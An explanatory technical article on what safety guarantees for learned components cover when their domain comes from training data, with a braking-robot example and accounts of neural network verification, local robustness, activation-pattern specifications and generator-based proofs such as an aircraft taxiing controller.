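# What a safety guarantee covers when its domain comes from training data

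## What does a safety guarantee say, and over which inputs?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, backed by a mathematical argument, that the system will not fail in a specified way under specified conditions. Those conditions are the guarantee's domain. For conventional software, such as a flight controller, engineers take the domain from a written specification of the inputs the software must handle. A machine-learned component often has no such specification, because developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can write down in full. They train the component on recorded examples, and those examples often end up determining the domain as well. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) repeat the slogan "data is the new specification" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

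A guarantee with such a domain can be entirely correct and still have no bearing on the situation in which the system is working.

### Two forms of guarantee

Most guarantees take one of two forms. The logical form is

*for every x in D, the property holds,*

where x is an input or a state of the world and D is a set of them. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a property holds throughout a stated set, produces guarantees of this kind. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how a verifier for neural networks works in practice: it searches D for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. An ordinary test checks one input, while the proof covers all of D, usually infinitely many inputs.

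*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) states a safety guarantee as an implication: if the input x meets a precondition, then the network's output meets a postcondition. Here the precondition is that x belongs to the domain D. An implication is true whenever its precondition is false, so nothing the system does outside D, however bad, can make the guarantee false.

The statistical form is

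*under the distribution P, failure has probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.*

Here ε limits the failure rate, and δ limits the chance that the developer has underestimated that rate because of an unlucky sample. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 independent test cases from P and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.997 to the power 1,000 is just under 0.05. The developer can therefore claim ε = 0.003 with δ = 0.05. Neither number includes the chance that the system will meet cases from a distribution other than P.

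Bensalem and colleagues concede that the statistical form is weaker, but they think the logical form is infeasible for real systems, whose environments are too uncertain. Both forms hold only within a limited domain. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares a verifier with a statistical classifier and finds that the verifier is exact within its domain while the classifier is only approximate, and that both need re-validation if the domain changes.

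### A braking robot on a wet floor

A wheeled robot brakes fully as soon as an obstacle is 0.5 m away. Its sensors measure speed and distance but not the friction between wheels and floor. The developers have logs of 1,000 runs, all on dry floors, at speeds up to 2 m/s. They know from separate tests that the floors' friction coefficient μ was between 0.6 and 0.9.

Assuming a level floor and brakes that act at once, a friction force of μmg removes the robot's kinetic energy, ½mv², over the stopping distance s. This gives s = v²/(2μg), with g = 9.81 m/s². The distance grows with speed and shrinks with friction, so the worst logged condition is top speed on the smoothest floor, where the robot needs 0.34 m to stop. The set D contains every combination of speed from 0 to 2 m/s and friction from 0.6 to 0.9. For every state in D the robot stops with at least 16 cm to spare, which proves it safe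 on D.

Then somebody mops the floor, and friction drops to 0.3.

| Situation | Speed (m/s) | Friction | Stopping distance (m) | In D? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst logged condition | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.34 | yes | stops |
| Wet floor, top speed | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.68 | no | hits the obstacle |
| Wet floor, moderate speed | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.38 | no | stops |
| Dry floor, too fast | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | no | hits the obstacle |

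On the wet floor, the robot hits the obstacle at any speed above about 1.72 m/s. The proof is correct, but it does not apply to friction of 0.3. The robot may well stay safe in a state outside D, as in the moderate-speed row, but the proof gives no grounds for expecting it to.

### Training data and deployment

P is the training distribution, the probability distribution that produces the recorded data, and Q is the deployment distribution, which produces the cases met in use. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region in which it can produce points. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it exactly as the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has positive probability.

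A novel state is a situation of a kind missing from the recorded data. It may be outside the support of P or just rare. If one run in 10,000 under P took place on a wet floor, 1,000 logged runs would include no wet floors about 90% of the time, so the logs alone cannot show whether a missing kind of situation is outside the support or just rare.

Developers can derive a domain from data in several ways. They may draw a small ball around each recorded point, or take the range of recorded values, as with the robot. They may fit a model to the data and keep the region that is likely under that model, or use a learned simulator in place of the world. For a statistical guarantee, they usually treat the recorded cases as a sample and take P to be the distribution that produced them.

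None of these has to match the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the developer intends the system to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, and the detector may never have learned it. If the robot's ODD is "indoor floors", the mopped floor, like the rare sign, is inside the ODD but may never have been learned.

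How much does a proof on D tell the developer about deployment? Split the failures by where they happen:

Q(failure) = Q(failure and x in D) + Q(failure and x outside D).

The proof makes the first term on the right zero. The second can be no larger than the probability of being outside D at all. So

**Q(failure) ≤ Q(x outside D).**

This holds only if x includes every quantity that affects the outcome, including friction, whether or not a sensor measures it. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of the same form for learning. If a predictor is right on a whole observed region, its error rate under any evaluation distribution is at most the probability that an input drawn from that distribution falls outside the region.

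The recorded data come from P, so they bear only on P(x outside D). If the developers had fixed D in advance and all 1,000 runs had then fallen inside it, P(x outside D) would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the calculation above. (Developers who draw D around the same 1,000 runs must accept a somewhat weaker figure, since those runs lie inside by construction.) But if the robot is used in a building where a fifth of its runs cross wet floor, Q(x outside D) is at least 20%, and the proof cannot give a limit on the collision rate below 20%. The true rate may be much lower, because slow runs end safely even on a wet floor, but the developers would have to extend the proof beyond D to show that.

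### Why more data from P cannot close the gap

Developers could hold identical logs for two buildings, one where the floors stay dry after deployment and one where they are always wet. The logs come from P in both cases, so any procedure that computes an upper limit on Q(x outside D) from the logs alone returns the same number for both buildings. That number must be 1 to be valid for the wet building, where every input is outside D. But a limit of 1 is valid for any building, so it is useless as a guarantee, however many runs the logs contain.

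Besides lacking data about Q, the developers may not know what happens outside the support of P. For the robot they do know, because the formula for stopping distance gives the result at friction 0.3 without any wet runs. A learned component seldom has such a formula. Chen and Xia prove that when deployment reaches outside the support of the training data, the average of a conditional probability learned from those data is arbitrary there. Without the formula, a distribution that produces only dry floors would be consistent with any collision rate on wet ones.

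Yang and colleagues show that a larger sample does not fix this either. (Their notation is reversed, with Q for training.) Suppose a class contains at least three candidate rules on an infinite set of inputs, and the evaluation distribution gives every input some probability. Then there is a training distribution, which can even be chosen to produce infinitely many different inputs, such that for every learner and every sample size, there is a true rule on which the learner's error exceeds a fixed level at least half the time. This happens because two rules can agree on every input that training can produce and differ on inputs that evaluation can produce.

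An assumption that links P to Q closes the gap. The simplest is that they are equal, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption and note that developers often make. A weaker assumption limits the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If that distance is at most τ, then Q(x outside D) ≤ P(x outside D) + τ, and a statistical guarantee of ε under P becomes one of ε + τ under Q. In the building with wet floors, τ is at least 0.2, because the probability of a wet floor is 0 under P and 0.2 under Q.

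The same total variation distance appears in a classic result by Ben-David and co-authors on learning in one setting for use in another, presented in Tian's course slides *Lecture 2* (2024). Under this result, the error in deployment is at most the best error achievable on the training distribution plus three terms: sampling error, any change in the rule that links input to outcome, and the total variation distance. Only the sampling term shrinks as the training sample grows.

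Assumptions that look weaker may be too weak. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined which assumptions are needed for learning across two distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents impossibility results from this line of work. Even if the rule linking input to outcome stays the same and some single predictor does well on both distributions, the two input distributions must also be close, in a sense suited to the class of predictors. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) puts the part of deployment that lies outside the training support into a separate term, which its algorithm assumes is small. This makes the assumption explicit, but it still needs a justification that labelled data from P cannot provide.

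### Three ways to leave the domain

A system can leave its domain when an input falls outside the recorded range, when a hidden condition changes but the input looks familiar, or when familiar inputs occur in different proportions. The standard terms only partly match these cases. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule relating inputs to outcomes stays the same, while in concept shift that rule changes.

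An unfamiliar input is easiest to notice when it falls outside the recorded range. If the robot rolls down a ramp and reaches 2.5 m/s, comparing its speed sensor's reading with the maximum in the logs reveals the problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which proposes a way to certify neural networks, relies on this kind of range check. Its training data cover every point of a discretised ODD, so an unfamiliar input can come only from outside the ODD's bounds.

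Such a check works only for the quantities in the input specification. On the mopped floor, the robot's sensors read 2 m/s and 0.5 m, which are within the range of its logs, and only the friction has changed. This is concept shift if x contains only those readings, because the same readings now lead to a different outcome. Adding friction to x makes it covariate shift, since the input has changed but the formula for stopping distance has not. Hodge and colleagues report a similar distinction from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Some shifts alter what the system observes, while others, such as a change in tyre friction, alter how the world responds.

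A safety guarantee can even depend on an unstated condition about the computer that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a verifier may correctly cover a network's output in exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces, because precision and rounding depend on the machine.

A proof that covers every state in D still holds when some states become more or less common, but a statistical guarantee may not. Suppose the developers let the robot brake later, at 0.3 m. At 2 m/s it now hits the obstacle on any floor with friction below about 0.68, so safety on D can no longer be proved and the developers can only measure a collision rate. If 1% of the logged runs were too fast for their floor, that rate is 1%. At a site with long, smooth corridors, where 30% of runs are too fast, it rises to 30%, even though each run looks like one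 in the logs.

This kind of shift is the easiest to repair. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for automatic emergency braking in cars. It adds up the failure rates in each condition, such as glare or a scratched lens, weighted by how often the car will meet that condition. When the proportions change and the new ones are known, the developers can update the weights and keep the measured rates. Weather that the certificate does not cover is missing from the sum, so Levy and Perl use a runtime monitor that triggers an emergency manoeuvre. The robot's logs similarly contain no collision rate for wet floors, so there is nothing to reweight.

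## What does a proof around individual data points cover?

The simplest way to turn recorded data into a domain is to take one recorded input and include everything close to it. Developers then try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same within a given distance of the recorded input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the most widely studied property in neural network verification. Researchers began studying it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network changes its answer.

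### The ball and the property

Let x₀ be the reference input, for instance an image of a handwritten digit, and let c be its correct class. Researchers usually measure distance by the L∞ norm, which for an image is the largest change to any single pixel. The ball of radius ε (a distance here, not a failure rate) is

*B(x₀, ε) = all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.*

A classifier computes a score F_j(x) for each class j and answers with the highest-scoring class. It is locally robust at x₀ if

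*for every x in B(x₀, ε) and every class j other than c, F_c(x) − F_j(x) > 0.*

This is the logical form of guarantee, with the ball as D. Many experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 means each of the 784 pixels can change independently by up to 5% of that range.

For the braking robot, a ball of radius r around a run at 2 m/s on a floor with friction 0.6 includes every speed and friction within r of those values. In the worst case, the speed is 2 + r and the friction is 0.6 − r, and the robot stops within 0.5 m only if r is at most about 0.135. The largest provable ball therefore extends down to a friction of about 0.465, well above the wet floor's 0.3. Around a slower run at 1 m/s on the same floor, a ball of radius 0.3 is provable, and it reaches the wet floor's friction.

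A proof over a ball around a data point can cover inputs that are not in the recorded data. The ball can extend only until the system fails in some direction, and it covers changes only in the quantities that make up the input.

### How a verifier proves it

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when the input to its ReLU is positive.

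Interval arithmetic, the proof method that needs the least computation, starts from the range of each pixel in the ball and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. These ranges include every value the neuron can take, but they are often too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both range from −2 to 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also ranges from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as independent and gives a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width, and such errors grow with depth.

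A tighter method, CROWN, bounds the output by linear functions of the original input, so it accounts for the inputs that y₁ and y₂ share. The bounds still have some looseness at each ReLU that could be either active or inactive within the ball, because CROWN has to enclose the ReLU's bend between straight lines.

If the lower bound on F_c − F_j is positive for every wrong class j, the proof is complete. Otherwise, either the network is unsafe or the bounds are too loose to prove it safe. To find out which, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, with one neuron active in the first and inactive in the second. In each case that neuron's ReLU is linear, so the bounds tighten. Branch and bound repeats the splitting until the verifier has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and in the worst case the number of cases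 grows exponentially.

### What certified accuracy reports

Researchers usually run the verifier on many test images and report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose own ball the verifier can prove. The figure depends heavily on the radius. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, tested several networks on MNIST. For one with four layers they give outcomes for 926 images:

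| Radius | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 518 | 340 | 68 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 584 | 182 |

The proved share falls from 56% at the smaller radius to 17% at the larger one. Each of the 518 proofs at the smaller radius is exact, but it covers only the ball around one image. If the images are independent draws from the training distribution P, the 56% sample average estimates how often the verifier would succeed on another image from P, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It does not estimate the success rate on images from a deployment distribution Q.

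Proofs around individual images also don't cover a new image unless it lies in a ball that the verifier has already proved. Otherwise, somebody has to run the verifier on the new image.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong result.

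α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won the competition. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. The networks range from an aircraft collision-avoidance controller with 5 inputs and 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism common in newer models, have only about 70,000 parameters.

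Memory is one limit on the size of network a verifier can handle. For a six-layer MNIST network, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took up about 1.5 MB, while the adjustable slopes for the verifier's linear bounds took up about 1.5 GB.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that extends to video classifiers, networks that operate on graphs, and small errors in a network's own weights. On four-frame videos of MNIST digits, it proved 7 of 10 cases at each radius tested, up to 3/255. It does not yet handle attention or models that generate their output step by step.

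For networks too large for an exact analysis, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode based on sampling. In a test on a small object detector, this mode established with 99.9% confidence that a new input from the sampling distribution would give an output inside the computed set with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee is statistical, so some inputs in the ball may still give outputs outside the set.

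Faster tools let developers prove guarantees for more balls around data points, and for larger networks, but they don't establish whether those balls contain any of the inputs the system will receive.

### Balls around training images miss the test images

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) use the name "data as specification" for defining correct behaviour by balls around labelled examples. They measured the L∞ distance between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition.

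If someone writes the same digit with a stroke two pixels further to the left, some pixels change from black to white, so the L∞ distance between the two images is close to 1.

Larger balls do not solve the problem, because they soon contain inputs that the network misclassifies. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 together with the closest training image. They found an altered version of that training image, within 0.2 of the original, that the network classifies as an 8. The test image is much further away. Any provable ball around the training image must exclude the altered version, so it is too small to contain the test image. They report that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

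These test images come from the same collection as the training images, and a good classifier gets nearly all of them right. A proof over balls can therefore fail to cover ordinary new inputs even when P and Q are the same.

### Regions defined by shared activations

Geng and colleagues proposed defining the domain by which neurons in the network are active. A neural activation pattern is a pair of disjoint sets of neurons, A and D. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is active and every neuron in D is inactive. The remaining neurons can be active or inactive. Two images can differ in many pixels and still follow the same pattern.

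Their algorithm derives a pattern for each class from the training images. It has one setting, the relaxing factor, written ρ here:

1. Run every training image of the class through the network, and count for each neuron how many of the images activate it.
2. Put the neuron into A if at least a share ρ of the images activate it.
3. Put it into D if at most a share 1 − ρ of them do.
4. Leave out all other neurons.

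A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns this class to every input that follows the pattern, anywhere in the input space.

At ρ = 1.00 a neuron enters the pattern only if all training images of the class agree on it. A lower factor tolerates some disagreement, so more neurons enter. Each of them adds a condition, and fewer images meet all the conditions. For the digit 0, the test set gave these counts:

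| Relaxing factor | Images of 0 that follow the pattern (of 980) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

The widest region contains nearly every 0, but a wide region is more likely to include inputs that the network assigns to another class, and one such input makes the proof fail. Extra conditions exclude some of these inputs. They also simplify verification, because fixing a neuron as active or inactive makes its ReLU linear before the search begins.

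The digit 1 shows both effects. At ρ = 1.00, 99% of the test images of a 1 followed the pattern, but the verifier could rule out only two of the nine possible wrong answers, even after the researchers restricted the region to a ball of radius 0.2 around one image. At ρ = 0.99, the verifier proved without the ball that every input following the pattern receives the answer 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 followed this pattern, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 84%.

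Like certified accuracy, the 84% is a share of a test sample. The proof does not cover the other 16%, but a program can identify those images by checking the network's activations as it runs. The proof also does not require the input to be a digit. If a photograph of a bicycle, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, activated the same neurons, the network would provably classify it as a 1.

### Later work on learned specifications

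The early patterns contained many unnecessary conditions. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from a provable pattern and tried to remove its neurons one at a time. They reran the verifier after each removal and restored the neuron if the proof failed. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480, in a network of 1,024 neurons.

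| Digit | Test images covered by the original pattern | Test images covered by the reduced pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 99% |
| 1 | 70% | 99% |
| 4 | 75% | 97% |

The follow-up measured somewhat lower values for the original patterns than the 2022 paper did. The full procedure took more than 700 verifier runs per digit. A randomised version needed about 30 and still covered about 93% to 94%. Balls of radius 0.2 again covered no test images.

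On MNIST, much of the difficulty in making a region both wide and provable came from unnecessary conditions. The method is still limited by what the verifier can handle. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the researchers could estimate patterns but could not prove anything about them, only observe that they rejected all the adversarial examples the researchers generated.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) learns a specification from labelled data without looking inside the network. It trains a decision tree, which divides the input space into boxes, and derives a required output for each box from the labels of the training points in it. A verifier can then check a network against these requirements.

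The accuracy of the requirements varies greatly between tasks. For detecting intrusions into a computer network, 99.96% of the test points in a box agreed with that box's requirement. The figure was 72% for predicting data throughput and 43% for steering radio beams, a task with 4,096 inputs. Nearly every test point fell into some box, as expected with a tree that divides up the whole space. Human-written requirements for the throughput task were more accurate, at 90%, but left about 59% of the test points without any requirement.

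Proving that a network meets an inaccurate specification can do harm. A network that provably met every throughput requirement would produce outputs that contradict the recorded value on 28% of the covered test points.

Jin and colleagues attach a statistical certificate to each box. With 50,000 examples, they calculate that the true accuracy of a requirement is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured one, at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the requirement was fixed before anyone drew the examples, but AutoSpec derives the requirement from those same examples. The calculation also counts every point outside the box as a success, so a requirement whose box contains 0.5% of the data would score 99.5% even if it were wrong about every point in the box. This helps explain how every requirement in the beam task could pass the researchers' check of its certificate while only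 43% of the test points agreed with the requirements.

### Certificates far from the data

Developers could avoid the problem of unseen inputs by running the verifier on each input as it arrives, which would give every input its own ball. But nobody knows the correct class of a new input, so the verifier has to use the network's own answer in place of c. A successful proof, or robustness certificate, then shows that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, whether or not that answer is correct.

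In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues prove that such certificates also exist for inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in a single region, where the score of one class grows faster than the others. That class's lead eventually exceeds any change that moving the input within a ball of fixed size can cause, so the certificate holds. The theorem applies to almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region and that the ball fits inside it.

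An input far from the training data can have a larger certified radius than one within the data's range. Suppose a network with one input x scores class A as 2·ReLU(x) and class B as ReLU(x) + 3, and all its training data lie between 0 and 6. It chooses class A whenever x is greater than 3. Its answer is therefore stable within any radius below 2 at x = 5, and within any radius below 100 at x = 103, which is far outside the training data.

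Real images cannot move arbitrarily far away, because their pixel values have a fixed range, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's setting is unlikely in practice. They therefore also compared how well certificates and standard detectors separate familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, which the training distribution would hardly ever produce. One detector uses the network's confidence in its top answer, and another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing would score 50.

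| Familiar images and training method | Unfamiliar images | Certificates | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with random noise | Japanese characters | 90.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Digits, ordinary training | Clothing | 78.3 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Traffic signs, with adversarial examples | House numbers | 70.3 | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Traffic signs, with examples of unfamiliar images | Animals and vehicles | 18.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 |

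Certificates distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the detectors did on some small digit networks, but less well on traffic signs. In the last row, the verifier certified unfamiliar images more readily than familiar ones, although the developers had trained that network specifically to recognise unfamiliar images. Treating a certificate as a sign of familiarity would have worked much worse than chance there. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with an OOD detector.

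### The purpose of local robustness

Local robustness still suits the purpose researchers designed it for, which is handling small perturbations of a given input, such as sensor noise or an attacker who can alter each pixel only slightly. The ball is the right domain here because it contains exactly the inputs that the noise or the attacker can produce. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how likely each input is, and it rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Geng and colleagues, who argue for activation patterns in the follow-up, also describe balls as a fair test of a model's robustness.

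Certificates can also help catch errors on familiar inputs. In experiments with German traffic signs, Franco and colleagues found that requiring a small certified margin removed about 75% of misclassified images and only about 11% of correctly classified ones. The usefulness of this filter depends on how often stable answers are correct under P.

The choice of radius still needs to be justified. Local robustness requires the network to give the reference label throughout the ball, but in a large ball that label can be wrong for some inputs. For one MNIST network at radius 0.03, Afzal and colleagues inspected by hand 695 counterexamples, in which a small change to an image had altered the network's answer. They judged 79 to be false alarms because the new answer was a reasonable reading of the altered image. One was a 0 that also looked like a 6, and a person might well have answered 6 too.

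## What does a proof cover when a learned model stands in for the world?

Developers can also train a second model on the recorded data and let it define the domain. The second model may generate the images a camera would take, estimate how typical an input is, or predict how a machine will move. A proof then covers everything the second model can produce. This can be far more than the recorded data, but the proof covers the real world only as far as the second model matches it.

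### Why exclude unrealistic inputs?

The most cautious domain would be the set of all possible inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this with a classifier for MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They used a verifier to try to prove that whenever the classifier outputs 7, it does so with high confidence. The verifier found a counterexample, but it was an image of meaningless noise. The same happened with the digit 8.

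A counterexample that is just noise reveals little about how the classifier handles digits. The requirement is partly at fault, because the classifier should have low confidence on noise. Limiting the requirement to images of digits makes it more accurate and easier to prove.

A safety proof for a machine that steers by camera cannot succeed if it must cover all possible images. If any image could appear at any position, an aircraft at the edge of a runway might receive the same image it would receive on the centreline, and no controller could tell the difference. The proof therefore needs a description of which images can occur in which state. Some methods, such as Tiler, use a geometric rule written by hand. Real scenery is often too complicated for such a rule, so other researchers learn the description from data.

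A learned description excludes noise because the recorded data contain none. For the same reason, it excludes rain, glare or a cracked lens if the data lack them, even though these can occur in deployment.

### The aircraft taxi proof

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a system that steers a taxiing Cessna 208B at 5 m/s, using images from a camera on the right wing. The state consists of p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway. A neural network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

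*φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.*

The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, and that it moves towards the centre.

The 10,000 images came from a flight simulator, all on one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and were reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels each. The aircraft was up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Standard methods for such proofs divide the controller's input space into cells, which is infeasible even for images this small. Splitting the range of each of the 128 pixels in two would give 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸.

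Katz and colleagues avoided this problem as follows:

1. They trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from recorded ones. The generator receives the state and two latent variables. These are numbers between −1 and 1 that account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
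2. They trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because the original design was unsuitable for most verifiers.
3. They connected the small generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes only four numbers, namely the two state variables and the two latent variables.
4. They divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values could produce.
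5. From these angles they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. In a time step Δt, p changes by vΔt sin θ and θ changes by (v/ℓ)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and ℓ is the 5 m between the front and back wheels.

These steps give a map of which cells can lead to which. To find the safe cells, the researchers marked every cell beyond the runway's edge, then repeatedly marked any cell that could lead to a marked one, until there were no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway. A marked cell may still be safe, because the calculation includes some movements that the aircraft would never make. On the runway, the marked cells were those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards.

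To study the second property, they started from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees and followed the map forwards. The set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Since no cell in that region leads out of it, the aircraft stays there.

The proof covers every state in the unmarked cells and allows for the worst image the generator can produce at each step. It even allows the latent variables to jump between steps in ways that real scenery would not.

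The generator replaces the camera's view, and the equations of motion replace the aircraft. Rain could invalidate both models at once, because it could change what the camera sees and the equations assume that the wheels roll without slipping.

### Trimming the generator's range

Katz and colleagues noticed in their first results that the generator often produced faulty images when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8.

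During training, both variables were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the trimmed range accounts for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the generator's output. The proof does not cover the other 36%, except for images that the generator can also produce from values in the trimmed range.

Removing faulty images is reasonable, since a real camera would not take them. But trimming can also remove realistic images on which the controller fails, and the risk is greater when developers trim after seeing the verifier's results. Katz and colleagues checked for such losses by measuring recall and found no significant decline.

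### Recall on the training images

Recall is the share of training images that the generator can closely reproduce. For each training image, an optimiser searches for the closest image that the generator can produce, and the training image counts as reproduced if the Euclidean distance between the two is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black, although the difference usually spreads over many pixels.

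The metric can detect a poor generator. Katz and colleagues also trained a small generator directly against the discriminator, and it produced only views that fall between the dashes of the centreline. The distances between its images and the training images were clearly larger than for the generator they used in the proof.

The proof covers a training image only if a generated image matches it exactly, because the controller may respond differently to two images that differ only slightly. Katz and colleagues suggest that future work add noise to the generated images, which would combine their method with local robustness.

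A larger problem is that the metric uses only the training images. If none of them shows rain, a generator that cannot produce rain can still have perfect recall. Held-out images from the same 200 m of runway would show whether the generator had memorised its training set, but they would not contain rain either. The developers need images from Q to find this gap. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

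In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) say there is still no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may meet in the real world. They kept the same generator and instead changed the assumption that the controller updates the steering once per second.

| Steering updates | Share of cells verified as safe |
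|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous (new method) | 84% |

Frequent updates normally improve control, but they make this kind of proof harder because each update adds some imprecision to the set of reachable cells.

For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error. They used two verifiers to check that the network's output stays within the margin. The verifiers gave no answer for around 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for one verifier. In a few of the other cells, they found outputs about 5% beyond the margin. Widening all margins by 10% still left 83% of the cells verified, but that figure depends on margins that the verifiers mostly could not confirm.

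### Selecting the most typical inputs

The trimmed latent range covers 64% of the generator's output, but not necessarily the most typical 64%. A generative adversarial network gives no direct way to calculate an image's probability. VeriFlow, the method of Abu Zaid and colleagues, uses a flow model, which allows that probability to be calculated directly.

A flow model is an invertible function F that turns a latent vector z into an input x = F(z). The vector z comes from a simple distribution with a known density p_B. The density of an input is then

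*p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x|,*

where the determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or compresses space around x. In VeriFlow the determinant is the same everywhere, so the inputs with the highest density are exactly those whose latent vectors have the highest density.

The main building block for this is a layer that splits its input into two parts, leaves the first unchanged, and adds a function of the first to the second. The layer shifts points without changing volume, and subtracting the same function reverses the shift.

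Abu Zaid and colleagues choose p_B so that the density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of z's entries (the L1 norm, written ‖z‖₁) and decreases as that sum grows. The most typical share q of the modelled data is then

*D_q = all F(z) with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r(q),*

where r(q) is the radius that contains probability q. In latent space this region is a ball with flat sides, which verifiers can describe by linear inequalities. The developers connect F to the classifier and verify the combined network over the ball. With this restriction, the counterexamples for the confidence requirement looked like real 7s and 8s.

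The excluded share, 1 − q, is a probability under the flow model, so it does not limit the actual risk. Suppose the robot's developers fit a one-dimensional flow to the friction values from their tests and obtain μ = 0.75 + 0.03z, where z has a Laplace distribution (a density that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero). The most typical 99% of values then lie between about 0.61 and 0.89. A friction of 0.3 corresponds to z = −15. Under the model, friction that low has a probability of about one in 6.5 million, but the true probability is one in five in a building where a fifth of the runs cross wet floor.

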